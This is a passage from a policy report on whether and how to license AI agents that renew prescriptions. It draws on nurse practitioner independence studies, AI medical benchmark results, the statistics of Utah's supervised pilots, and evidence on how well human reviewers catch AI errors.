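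None of these milder rules would by itself let an AI system prescribe drugs, because states reserve prescribing for licensed people. A state that wanted to rely on certification or bonding would first have to lift that restriction for AI, and then resist pressure to tighten the rules. Friedman predicted that occupations would push to turn registration into certification and certification into licensing, and licensing did eventually replace most of the milder laws.

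## What happened when nurse practitioners and others were allowed to work unsupervised?

Nurse practitioners are the closest human precedent for letting a less-credentialed worker act alone. They train for about half as many years as physicians, and KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners* (2026) counts 375,650 of them in the United States. When states stopped requiring physicians to supervise them, patients generally got more care, and most measures of harm did not get worse. But in veterans' emergency departments, patients who saw a nurse practitioner instead of a physician cost more to treat and were somewhat more likely to need a hospital soon afterward. These results are compatible because ending a supervision rule is different from replacing a physician with a nurse practitioner.

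### What supervision consists of

Twenty-seven states grant nurse practitioners full practice authority, according to the AANP count in Becker's. The other 23 require supervision or a collaborative agreement, or limit where nurse practitioners can do some of their work.

Other counts are higher. CM&F Group's *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026), an insurer's guide, counts about 30 states, up from 22 in 2020. The number depends partly on how states that attach conditions are classified. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) includes Virginia, which required five years of full-time experience first, and Colorado, which required 3,600 hours of mentorship. *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare* (2026), by the law professor McMichael, also classifies some states differently from AANP. It treats collaboration and supervision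 as the same because both require a physician's oversight.

Physician oversight varies a lot by state. In Missouri, a nurse practitioner must submit at least 10% of patient charts to the physician every 14 days, and the physician must review at least 20% of charts that involve controlled substances, according to Zivian Health's *Collaborating in Missouri*. Tennessee may also require review of a set share of charts, but every 30 days, while California largely leaves chart review to each practice's own procedures (Turitzin, 2026, *Chart Review Requirements by State (NP Guide)*). North Carolina requires the physician and nurse practitioner to be continuously available to each other, if only by telephone, and to review their agreement once a year.

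Some states also regulate the distance between a nurse practitioner and the collaborating physician. In Mississippi, their agreement triggers an extra review if they are more than 75 miles apart, and the two must meet face to face every quarter, according to Single Aim Health's *NP Collaborating Physician Proximity Requirements*. The Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure lifts the mileage limit for primary care if, among other conditions, the physician can read the nurse practitioner's electronic records. Missouri exempts nurse practitioners who work only by telehealth from its distance rule.

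As in Texas, none of these rules requires a physician to approve a prescription before the patient gets it. The North Carolina Nurses Association, which wants the state to repeal its rule, called the supervision "perfunctory at best" in Carolina Journal's *Regulations on NC nurses are unfair, anticompetitive, and expensive*.

Even light supervision can be a serious barrier, because the nurse practitioner has to find a physician willing to provide it. *Just What the Nurse Practitioner Ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2017) reports anecdotal evidence that many struggle to find or afford one, and that some have had to move or stop practicing when their physician moved, retired or died. Full practice authority therefore removes a constraint on where and how much nurse practitioners can work, as well as a check on what they do.

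### What changed when states dropped the rule

Ahn counts 19 states that granted full practice authority between 2010 and 2021. Because these states acted at different times, researchers could compare changes in them with changes in states that kept their rules, much as Anderson and colleagues did for midwives.

Prices were lower where nurse practitioners had more independence. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) used insurance claims to study well-child visits, which are routine checkups for children. Stricter rules raised the price of a visit by 3–16%. Under looser rules, nurse practitioners earned more and physicians earned less, which suggests that the two compete for some of the same work. Kleiner and colleagues found no sign that the rules affected quality or safety, but they say only that the outcomes they measured "might be connected"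 to quality and safety.

In *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that independence led to more frequent routine checkups, better care, and less emergency room use by patients with conditions that good outpatient care can often control, such as diabetes. They attribute these effects to less administrative work for physicians and nurse practitioners and easier access to care for patients.

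Alexander and Schnell studied prescribing, the part of the job closest to Utah's AI pilots. They compared surveys and death records with changes from 1990 to 2014 in whether nurse practitioners could prescribe without a physician's involvement. Independent prescribing reduced the time people reported in poor mental health by 0.17 days a month, or about 5%. The improvement was at least twice as large in places with few psychiatrists. In those places, deaths related to mental health fell by a further 11% and suicides by a further 7%. The estimate of the effect on deaths nationwide was too imprecise to be sure of.

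The likely reason is that more people got medication. Prescription records from 2006 to 2014 show more use of antidepressants and antipsychotics among people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Opioid prescriptions also rose, which is a danger of letting more people prescribe. But Alexander and Schnell's count of deaths includes accidental drug poisonings, so any additional overdoses were too few to cancel out the benefit.

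McMichael has the broadest recent data on hospital care, covering adults with all types of insurance in more than 20 states from 2010 to 2019. Full practice authority reduced admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure, and the reductions tended to be largest among Medicaid patients. Patients still admitted for these two conditions stayed longer on average, which fits McMichael's explanation that earlier treatment kept milder cases out of the hospital. The results for asthma and chronic lung disease were weaker, and the estimate for heart failure was inconclusive.

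There is less direct evidence on mistakes. Markowitz and Smith (2023), in *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm*, found that full practice authority did not increase malpractice payouts or disciplinary and similar reports against nurse practitioners. Payouts against physicians may have fallen, perhaps because physicians were no longer responsible for nurse practitioners' decisions. Malpractice claims are a crude measure of harm, though, since many injured patients never make one. Chung and Trudeau (2025), in *The effect of expansion of nurse practitioner scope of practice*, found no increase in deaths from COVID-19 under wider scope. That result is too narrow to support CM&F Group's claim that emergency waivers during the pandemic "proved" that nurse practitioners could practice safely without oversight.

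States have restricted certified nurse-midwives, who are registered nurses with graduate training in attending births, in much the same way as nurse practitioners. *Competitive Effects of Scope of Practice Restrictions* found that states without these restrictions had lower rates of induced labor and cesarean births, and that the restrictions had no effect on infants' health.

### The newest study is less favorable

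Ahn (2026), in *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence*, used a national household survey to follow patients in states that changed their rules between 2010 and 2019 to let nurse practitioners work unsupervised. The sickest patients, those with three or more chronic conditions, made 0.29 more visits a year to nurse practitioners, an increase of 46%, and slightly fewer to primary care physicians. Healthier patients' visits did not change significantly.

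Among people with fewer existing conditions, the chance of being newly diagnosed with high blood pressure also rose by 3.4 percentage points, and with arthritis by 3.1 points. But patients did not become healthier. Their physical health scores fell by about 0.6 points a year, too little to matter clinically. Emergency room visits rose modestly among the sickest patients, and hospitalizations did not change.

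Ahn's possible explanations are that nurse practitioners found diseases that others had missed, diagnosed too much, or treated some patients inadequately. They wrote more prescriptions after the reforms, and there was little evidence that they closely followed antibiotic guidelines. The survey data cannot show which explanation is right.

These findings do not fit well with those of Traczynski and Udalova, who found less emergency room use among patients with manageable conditions. Both studies used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which Alexander and Schnell consider too small to compare groups of patients reliably. McMichael's hospital records are much larger, so they are better evidence of whether the reforms kept people out of the hospital, though they do not show whether patients felt better.

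### Nurse practitioners and physicians in the emergency room

*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) comes much closer than these studies to showing what happens when the same patient sees a nurse practitioner instead of a physician. It examines 1.1 million visits to 44 Veterans Health Administration emergency departments in the three years after the agency gave its nurse practitioners full practice authority in December 2016.

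Emergency departments gave nurse practitioners healthier patients than they gave physicians, so a simple comparison makes the nurse practitioners look better. Their patients stayed for an average of 120 minutes, compared with 175 for the physicians' patients, and cost less to treat. Within 30 days, 0.8% of the nurse practitioners' patients had a preventable hospitalization, compared with 1.4% of the physicians' patients.

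Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using the staff schedule. Departments set their schedules months ahead, so a patient who arrives on a Tuesday morning may happen to find two nurse practitioners on duty, or none. A patient is more likely to see one when more are working. Patients were about equally sick however many nurse practitioners were on duty, so any difference in their outcomes should come from who treated them.

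The comparison then reversed and favored physicians. Seeing a nurse practitioner lengthened the visit by 11% and raised the cost of emergency care by 7% and preventable hospitalizations by 20%, or about one more for every 400 patients. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 34 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients to 11 more.

Nurse practitioners seem to have known that they were less certain. They ordered more scans and X-rays and consulted specialists more often. They prescribed fewer opioids, which can lead to addiction when prescribed unnecessarily, and more antibiotics, since failing to prescribe one can leave a dangerous infection untreated. Both prescribing choices make sense for someone with less diagnostic skill. Their patients still came back with infections more often, so these precautions did not fully make up for the gap in skill.

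The gaps in time and cost were smaller for simpler cases. Chan and Chen estimate that having nurse practitioners treat a quarter of the agency's emergency patients, with an average mix of cases, would cost a net $129 million a year, even after accounting for their lower pay. If they treated the simplest quarter of cases instead, the net cost would be $29 million. Both estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the extra medical spending used to calculate the larger one includes zero.

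Preventable hospitalizations followed the opposite pattern, which makes it harder to conclude that simple cases are safe to hand over. Nurse practitioners increased these hospitalizations among less complex patients but reduced them by three percentage points among patients with the most severe conditions, after keeping those patients about twice as long and admitting many more of them at the first visit. This extra caution, which patients who only seemed to have a simple problem got less of, may have protected those who were obviously ill.

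Chan and Chen also measured each person's productivity by the total cost of the care that followed, including hospital stays. The typical variation within each profession was about three times the average gap between the two. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner performed better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Pay and the difficulty of assigned cases depended heavily on a person's profession, but hardly at all on how well that person performed within it.

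### Why both results can be true

Whether adding nurse practitioners helps depends on what care, if any, their patients would otherwise get. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 1,000 people in a town need treatment but its physicians have time to treat only 700. Suppose also that serious complications affect 1% of patients treated by physicians, 1.2% of those treated by nurse practitioners, and 3% of those who go untreated.

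| Who treats the 1,000 patients | Expected complications |
|---|---|
| Physicians treat 700; 300 get no care | 16 |
| Physicians treat 700; nurse practitioners treat 300 | 10.6 |
| Physicians treat 400; nurse practitioners treat 300; 300 get no care | 16.6 |

The nurse practitioners are 20% worse than the physicians in every row. They prevent about a third of the town's complications when they treat people who had no clinician, but add a few when they take over a physician's patients. The state reforms mostly resemble the second row, which is why Alexander and Schnell found the largest benefits where psychiatrists are scarce. Chan and Chen's comparison resembles the third row.

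In *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, an interview the AMA published, Chan told Smith that most earlier research examines what happens to overall outcomes when a state allows independence, which "is not the same" as examining what happens when a patient sees a nurse practitioner rather than a physician. The AMA presents the study as evidence against independent practice. Chan was more careful, calling a professional title a "coarse signal" of productivity and warning that the results might not apply to primary care.

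The study also cannot show that supervision would have helped, because every nurse practitioner in it worked without a supervision requirement. Chan suggested future research on whether supervision, further training or decision support could narrow the gap. So although the study is the strongest evidence that physicians perform better, a legislature cannot learn from it whether to require physicians to review nurse practitioners' charts.

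In primary care, direct comparisons provide weaker evidence but show a smaller gap. Chan and Chen discuss a study by Currie and Zhang (2025), which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the veterans' system may do no worse than physicians, though most of these nurse practitioners and physician assistants worked under physician oversight. Earlier randomized trials also found no difference, but some included fewer than ten clinicians of each kind. The VA Evidence-based Synthesis Program's *The Quality of Care Provided by Advanced Practice Nurses* detected no differences in health status, quality of life, deaths or hospitalizations, but concluded that the evidence could not rule them out.

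### How much of this applies to AI agents?

The reforms somewhat support widening an AI agent's scope one task at a time, as states often did with nurse practitioners. Kentucky let them prescribe ordinary drugs independently before it did the same for controlled substances. Nevada let them prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs only if they had either two years or 2,000 hours of practice, or a protocol with a physician. No study here compares gradual reform with sudden reform, so the main argument for going slowly is the chance to measure the results of each step before taking the next. Hospital and death records made such measurement possible for nurse practitioners.

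But nurse practitioners had already been examining patients and writing prescriptions for years, usually without advance approval, when states removed the remaining oversight. Utah's agents have no such record. Doctronic's second phase would end a physician's advance approval of each renewal, which is a bigger change than dropping a monthly chart review, and none of these studies tested anything like it.

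Nurse practitioners are also trained clinicians who can recognize a problem that no rule covers. In the emergency departments, they asked for help more often than physicians did, without being required to. Utah's software may also refer the right patients to a physician, but the nursing studies are not evidence that it will. The warning in those studies about simple cases applies here because a problem may be hard to recognize when renewing a stable patient's pills.

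AI agents may not improve access in the same way either. Nurse practitioners are more likely than physicians to work in rural areas and inner cities and to accept public insurance. An agent that renews prescriptions for $4 could reach many of the same people, but only those who already have a prescription. It would not detect undiagnosed high blood pressure in someone who has not seen a clinician for years, and detecting such cases is one of the clearest effects in Ahn's results. An agent allowed to diagnose and start treatment might detect them, but with greater risk.

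The variation among individuals may be the most useful finding for a regulator. If a person's profession is such a poor guide to how well they perform, the label "clinical AI" will be an even poorer guide to how well systems from different companies perform. That favors licensing each system on its own results, as the academic proposals would, over a law that allows or bans AI as a class.

The results would have to come from a fair comparison. Like the nurse practitioners, Utah's agents get the easier patients, because the agreements exclude risky drugs and send complicated cases to physicians. An operator could therefore report fewer hospitalizations than physicians do and still be providing worse care. Chan and Chen needed years of staffing records to correct for this difference in patients. A state could avoid the problem by having the operator randomly assign eligible patients to the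 software or a physician, then comparing outcomes for everyone in each group, including patients the software referred to physicians.

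## Can an AI agent be tested for a license as a person is?

An AI agent can take the same examination as a person, but its score is a much weaker guide than a person's to how it will treat patients. A supervised trial with real patients is a better test. Trials as small as Utah's can reveal that an agent often disagrees with physicians, but they cannot show that serious harm is rare. The results may also stop applying once someone changes the model.

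### Why examinations work for people

A licensing examination samples a few hundred of the thousands of situations a clinician will face. This works because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. Someone who can explain why two drugs interact has usually spent years in classrooms and on hospital wards and learned about many other drugs. That person can also do things no examiner would bother to test, such as reading a pill bottle or noticing that a patient is confused.

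*Can GPT-5 Support Licensing Examination Preparation?* cites research finding that passing a licensing examination is correlated with better patient outcomes. The examination may not fully explain this correlation, because candidates also need a degree and supervised practice. In early midwifery, requiring an examination in addition to basic instruction made no measurable difference.

Examiners also assume that the person they test is the person who will practice. A test center can check a candidate's identity, and a nurse who passes in June will have much the same knowledge and habits in July.

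### How well AI systems score

Written examinations stopped being difficult for the best AI models some time ago. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. The models scored between 95.6% and 97.2%, with no significant differences between them. A rule like Bergman's, which requires an AI system to match the median human score, would probably admit every leading model and not help a regulator choose among them.

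Simulated cases are more demanding because the system has to decide what to ask. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system that requests information and tests before making a diagnosis. The system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

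These impressive results make it hard to argue that AI lacks the medical knowledge for a license. But the physicians worked without the specialists who normally help with such cases, and no patient received treatment. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

High scores on multiple-choice tests can also depend on the format. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that hiding the answer options cut accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA, a widely used set of licensing-style questions, and by 3.9% on a harder set. People also do better when they can see the options, so some drop is expected. More surprisingly, *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed 59.1% of a medical model's answers. The model chose the first option 45.9% of the time, although that option was correct only 32.2% of the time.

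Another check is to remove the correct answer. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" and having a clinician confirm that this is now correct. A model that merely recognizes a familiar answer will then pick a wrong one. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a similar test, with questions altered so that no option was correct and the model should have declined to choose. Accuracy fell substantially for all but one of the models.

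An AI licensing examination could avoid most of these problems by using new, secret questions that are not multiple-choice. Secrecy may matter less than expected, since 86 models scored almost the same on published and unpublished questions in a factual test by the firm Artificial Analysis.

### Getting the same question right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that can do easy tasks do them reliably. It used 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

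The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. An examiner who asks each question once would miss most of that difference.

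These figures do not show that people are more reliable, since the human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is worse than the best models, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some model had already failed. For licensing, the more important finding is that people and models fail at different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and found counting objects and reading text in images among the easiest tasks, though models did poorly at both.

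An exam for an AI medical agent that works from photographs would need to test basic skills that examiners take for granted in people, such as reading a label. Doctronic's software begins by reading a photograph of a pill bottle, though it also checks pharmacy records, which should catch some misreadings. Nolla's software works from photographs of a patient's face. The exam would need to include blurred labels and bad lighting.

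The results also weaken the case for sampling. A model's failure on one question in a group only weakly predicted failure on the other three. For the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had only one question that the model ever got wrong. An agent's correct handling of one drug interaction may therefore be weaker evidence about similar interactions than a pharmacist's would be.

### Knowing when not to answer

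A safe clinician has to recognize when a question is too hard and pass it to someone else. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures something close to this. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right, which also include those it answers partially or declines to answer. The lowest rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

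Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model, answered 68% of questions correctly. Its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it got about 22% wrong. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. An examination that counted only correct answers would rank Fable first, even though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini.

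Carbon's pattern would usually be safer for a prescribing agent that can refer difficult cases to a physician. Examiners could subtract points for wrong answers, and subtract the most for dangerous ones. They should also test the whole agent instead of the model alone, because an agent that can look up a drug may need to guess less.

Bressman argues that passing a board-style examination is "no longer a meaningful benchmark". He wants tests for the particular ways generative AI fails, including making things up, telling people what they want to hear, and giving unpredictable answers. Much of this testing seems possible before a system treats anyone, since Kelly and colleagues and Artificial Analysis already do some of it.

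### What happens when real people use the system

Even a well-designed examination can miss problems that arise when patients use the software. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to imagine they had the symptoms in a written scenario. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

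When given the full scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the group without chatbots, and they were no better than that group at deciding what to do.

Part of the trouble was that people left out relevant information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

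Chatbots' scores on licensing-style questions did not predict how well people did when using them. In several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it reached the right answer. Testing with AI-simulated patients did not solve the problem, because they got better results than real people and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

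The chatbots in this study date from 2024, and newer models may be better at drawing out what a patient has forgotten to mention. Utah's agents also ask a set series of questions instead of waiting for the patient to volunteer information. But a regulator cannot assume that either difference closes the gap. Medical schools hire actors to play patients, and an examination for AI could similarly have several hundred ordinary people play patients, because they would make the mistakes that real patients make.

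### What a supervised trial can show

A supervised trial tests the agent on the work it will do, but someone has to decide how many cases are enough. The first stage of Legion's trial in Utah covers 250 requests and requires more than 98% agreement with physicians, which allows at most four disagreements.

Suppose physicians would disagree with a system in 3% of cases over the long run. It should fail, because 250 requests would contain 7.5 disagreements on average. But some batches will contain four or fewer by luck. If the cases are independent, the chance of this is

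P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(250, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 4, or about 0.13.

The system would therefore pass about 13% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other systems and for Legion's second stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests.

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
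| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero |

The two stages together are a fairly strict test of agreement, but physicians in the second stage review each request only after the software has acted. A system with a 3% disagreement rate would typically reach its tenth disagreement after about 330 requests, so the state should count disagreements during the trial instead of waiting for all 1,000 requests.

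The state should also limit retries. A person who fails an examination has to study and wait, but a company could adjust its software's instructions and start again the next day. Even if the adjustments made no difference, a system with a 3% disagreement rate would have about a 34% chance of passing the first stage at least once in three attempts.

A trial this size is much less informative about rare harm. If each case has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the rule of three, the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is roughly 3/n. For Legion's 1,250 requests, that rate is 0.24%, the figure of about 1 in 400 mentioned earlier. It equals 2,400 serious injuries per million renewals, 80 times the break-even rate of 30 per million in the earlier example of $30 renewals.

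The true rate could be zero, but the trial cannot distinguish a very safe system from one that would be disastrous on a large scale.

Testing can also miss unusual patients. If a dangerous combination of circumstances affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that it will not appear in 250 cases and a 29% chance that it will not appear in 1,250. Utah later reduced this risk by requiring a separate 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs.

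### Agreement with physicians is not the same as good care

A high agreement rate can be easy to achieve. Suppose a physician would refuse one renewal request in 100. A program that approved every request without reading it would agree with the physician 99% of the time, and would pass Legion's first stage in 89% of trials. Reporting approvals and denials separately, as Doctronic does, would not expose this program, because it would deny nothing and 99% of its approvals would match the physician's decisions.

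A more useful measure is how often the software refused requests that a physician would refuse. Only two or three such requests would appear among 250 requests, so examiners would have to add prepared cases, such as one involving a patient who has recently become pregnant.

The software and the physician can also make the same mistake. If neither has evidence that a patient's kidneys have deteriorated, both may approve the patient's metformin, and the trial will count this as agreement.

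A rule that rewards agreement with physicians may also exclude a system that is better than they are. In Microsoft's emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. At most, both could be right in 47% of cases and both wrong in 20%, so they would have to disagree in at least 33%. Renewing a prescription is much simpler than diagnosing an emergency, so the problem is smaller in Utah's refill pilots. It would become serious if a state used the same rule for agents that diagnose.

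A trial in Kenya shows that clinicians reviewing an AI's advice can be wrong and that outcomes are hard to measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without an AI assistant. The assistant issued a red alert when it classified something in an officer's notes as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and considered the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of them. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5%, and the panel judged 71.6% of their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. A regulator that scored the AI by its agreement with these officers would have marked down much sound advice.

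Experts also gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the assistant. But among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officers had the assistant and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The higher ratings therefore did not come with a clear benefit for patients, although the trial could have missed a modest one.

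Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. No state could demand that before issuing a first license. A state could instead start with more common outcomes, such as whether blood pressure stays under control, and make continued data collection on rare ones a condition of the license.

### When the agent changes

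An agent consists of a model, written instructions, tools such as a pharmacy database, and settings that determine how much computing it does before answering. Changing any of these could change its decisions. A license therefore has to specify whether it covers one exact combination or a product whose parts may change.

An AI agent's test results depend heavily on its underlying model. Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several companies and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the improvement came from the stronger models and that MAI-DxO added to it. If a company replaced the model but kept the product name, the old test results would be weak evidence of how the new system performs.

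Settings can matter nearly as much. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict reliability measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%, while Gemini 4 Neon's barely changed. A company that reduces reasoning to save money could therefore make its agent less reliable.

Licensing a frozen version of the agent would keep the test results valid but deny patients the benefit of improvements, which can be large. On the same measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. The company that operates the agent may also be unable to freeze it. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and rerouted requests for it to a newer model before Kelly and colleagues could run their final tests.

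Retesting every year or two, as the academic proposals suggest, would not be frequent enough on its own. Of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, 16 came out in the roughly four months between the end of question writing in July 2026 and the paper's publication in November. The Cicero bill would not require a retest before a changed model went into use.

A better rule would require a retest whenever a company makes a change that could affect clinical decisions. Much of this retesting is cheap for software. The company could run the new version on requests the old one had handled, and physicians could examine the cases where the two versions disagreed. The AI in the Kenyan trial cost about $0.04 per patient. At that price, repeating Legion's 1,250 requests would cost $50 and repeating 100,000 would cost $4,000, plus the physicians' time.

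Old cases are a limited test of a new version of an agent, because the new version may ask a question the old one did not, and nobody knows what the patient would have answered. A substantial change would therefore still call for a short period of supervised work with new patients.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose testing agents continuously. In their design, an agent earns permission for each skill separately. To advance, it needs a low and falling rate of human corrections, and a person has to approve the promotion. If corrections rise above a set level, the agent automatically loses that permission and has to qualify again. A state could likewise grant separate permissions for different groups of drugs, so that a bad update to the rules for blood thinners would not interrupt renewals of asthma inhalers.

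The design has little evidence behind it so far. Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, tried parts of it on 40 to 60 prompts at a time, with another AI model as the judge. They also point out that corrections may be rare because the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, a weakness that applies equally to Utah's agreement rates. They recommend occasionally planting test cases to see whether the reviewer notices.

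## Does human supervision catch an AI agent's errors?

Human supervisors catch some of an AI agent's errors, but how many they catch depends largely on when they look at the work and whether they have independent evidence to check it against. In recent experiments, pathologists who examined the tissue themselves seldom followed a wrong AI suggestion. Physicians who received flawed diagnostic advice did considerably worse than those who received sound advice, even though all had taken a course on using AI critically. Supervisors can also overrule an AI system when it is right.

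### Four forms of supervision

A license could require a clinician to approve each action in advance, review each one afterward, review a sample, or be available when someone asks for help. Utah's pilots begin with advance approval and end with sampling, and physicians are available throughout. Supervision of nurse practitioners usually combines sampling with availability.

| Form of supervision | What it can prevent | What it costs |
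|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Any error the clinician notices | Clinician time for every case, and a wait for the patient |
| Review of every action afterward | Harm that develops slowly, and repeats of the same error | About as much clinician time, but no wait |
| Review of a sample afterward | Repeats of common errors | A small share of that time |
| Availability on request | Errors that the patient, the pharmacist or the agent suspects | Little time per case, but someone must be on call |

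Reviewing an agent's work afterward helps only if there is still time to act. A physician who discovers the next morning that an agent renewed a prescription at the wrong dose can phone the patient, but the call comes too late if the patient has already reacted badly to the first pill.

Sampling finds very few individual errors. If clinicians review 5% of cases and detect 80% of the errors in them, they find 4% of all errors (0.05 × 0.80), and only after the action takes effect. If an agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 1% wrong, it makes ten errors a month, and its reviewers find one about every two and a half months.

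Sampling is more likely to reveal an error that recurs. If reviewers have an independent 4% chance of catching each instance, the chance that they have found at least one after n instances is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 74 instances. But if reviewers lack the laboratory result that would reveal the error, they will miss every instance.

A supervisor who is available on request can help only if someone recognizes that a case needs attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A regulator therefore can't tell from a system's accuracy how much supervision it needs.

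Checking can also take longer than doing the work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that in a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 online conversations with patients, AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could add to clinicians' editing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians in a Dutch hospital started from the AI's draft in 58% of 919 replies, and kept more than a tenth of its text in fewer than half of those. A yes-or-no decision about a refill should be quicker to check than a letter if the reviewer has the relevant records.

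### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment with mammograms in which the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46% when they saw a wrong suggestion they believed came from an AI system.

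A randomized trial in 2025 tested whether training protects physicians from being misled by AI errors. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan first completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic advice from GPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases.

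Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the whole difference in reasoning scores came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted it.

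The trial was small and had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better alone. Its error rate was also much higher than anyone would tolerate in a licensed agent. Rarer errors would harm fewer patients, but reviewers might be less likely to notice each one, because after long runs of correct output they have little reason to keep checking.

Experience seems to reduce automation bias. In a randomized simulation of breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less of it among residents with more training, though only about 20 residents took part. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This could be a problem for refill reviews, because approving a refill takes one click, but checking that the patient's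 kidneys are still healthy may mean tracking down a test from another clinic.

### Where review worked

Pathologists did much better in a randomized crossover trial of software that interprets lung tissue. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the wrong prediction and became less accurate as a result in only 12 of those 120. Overall, the software improved their diagnoses more often than it harmed them.

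Most of the emergency physicians in one study also caught a serious fabrication in an AI draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in.

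*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians in ordinary practice copied what an AI system had prepared before the appointment. Physicians who had the AI's help wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught.

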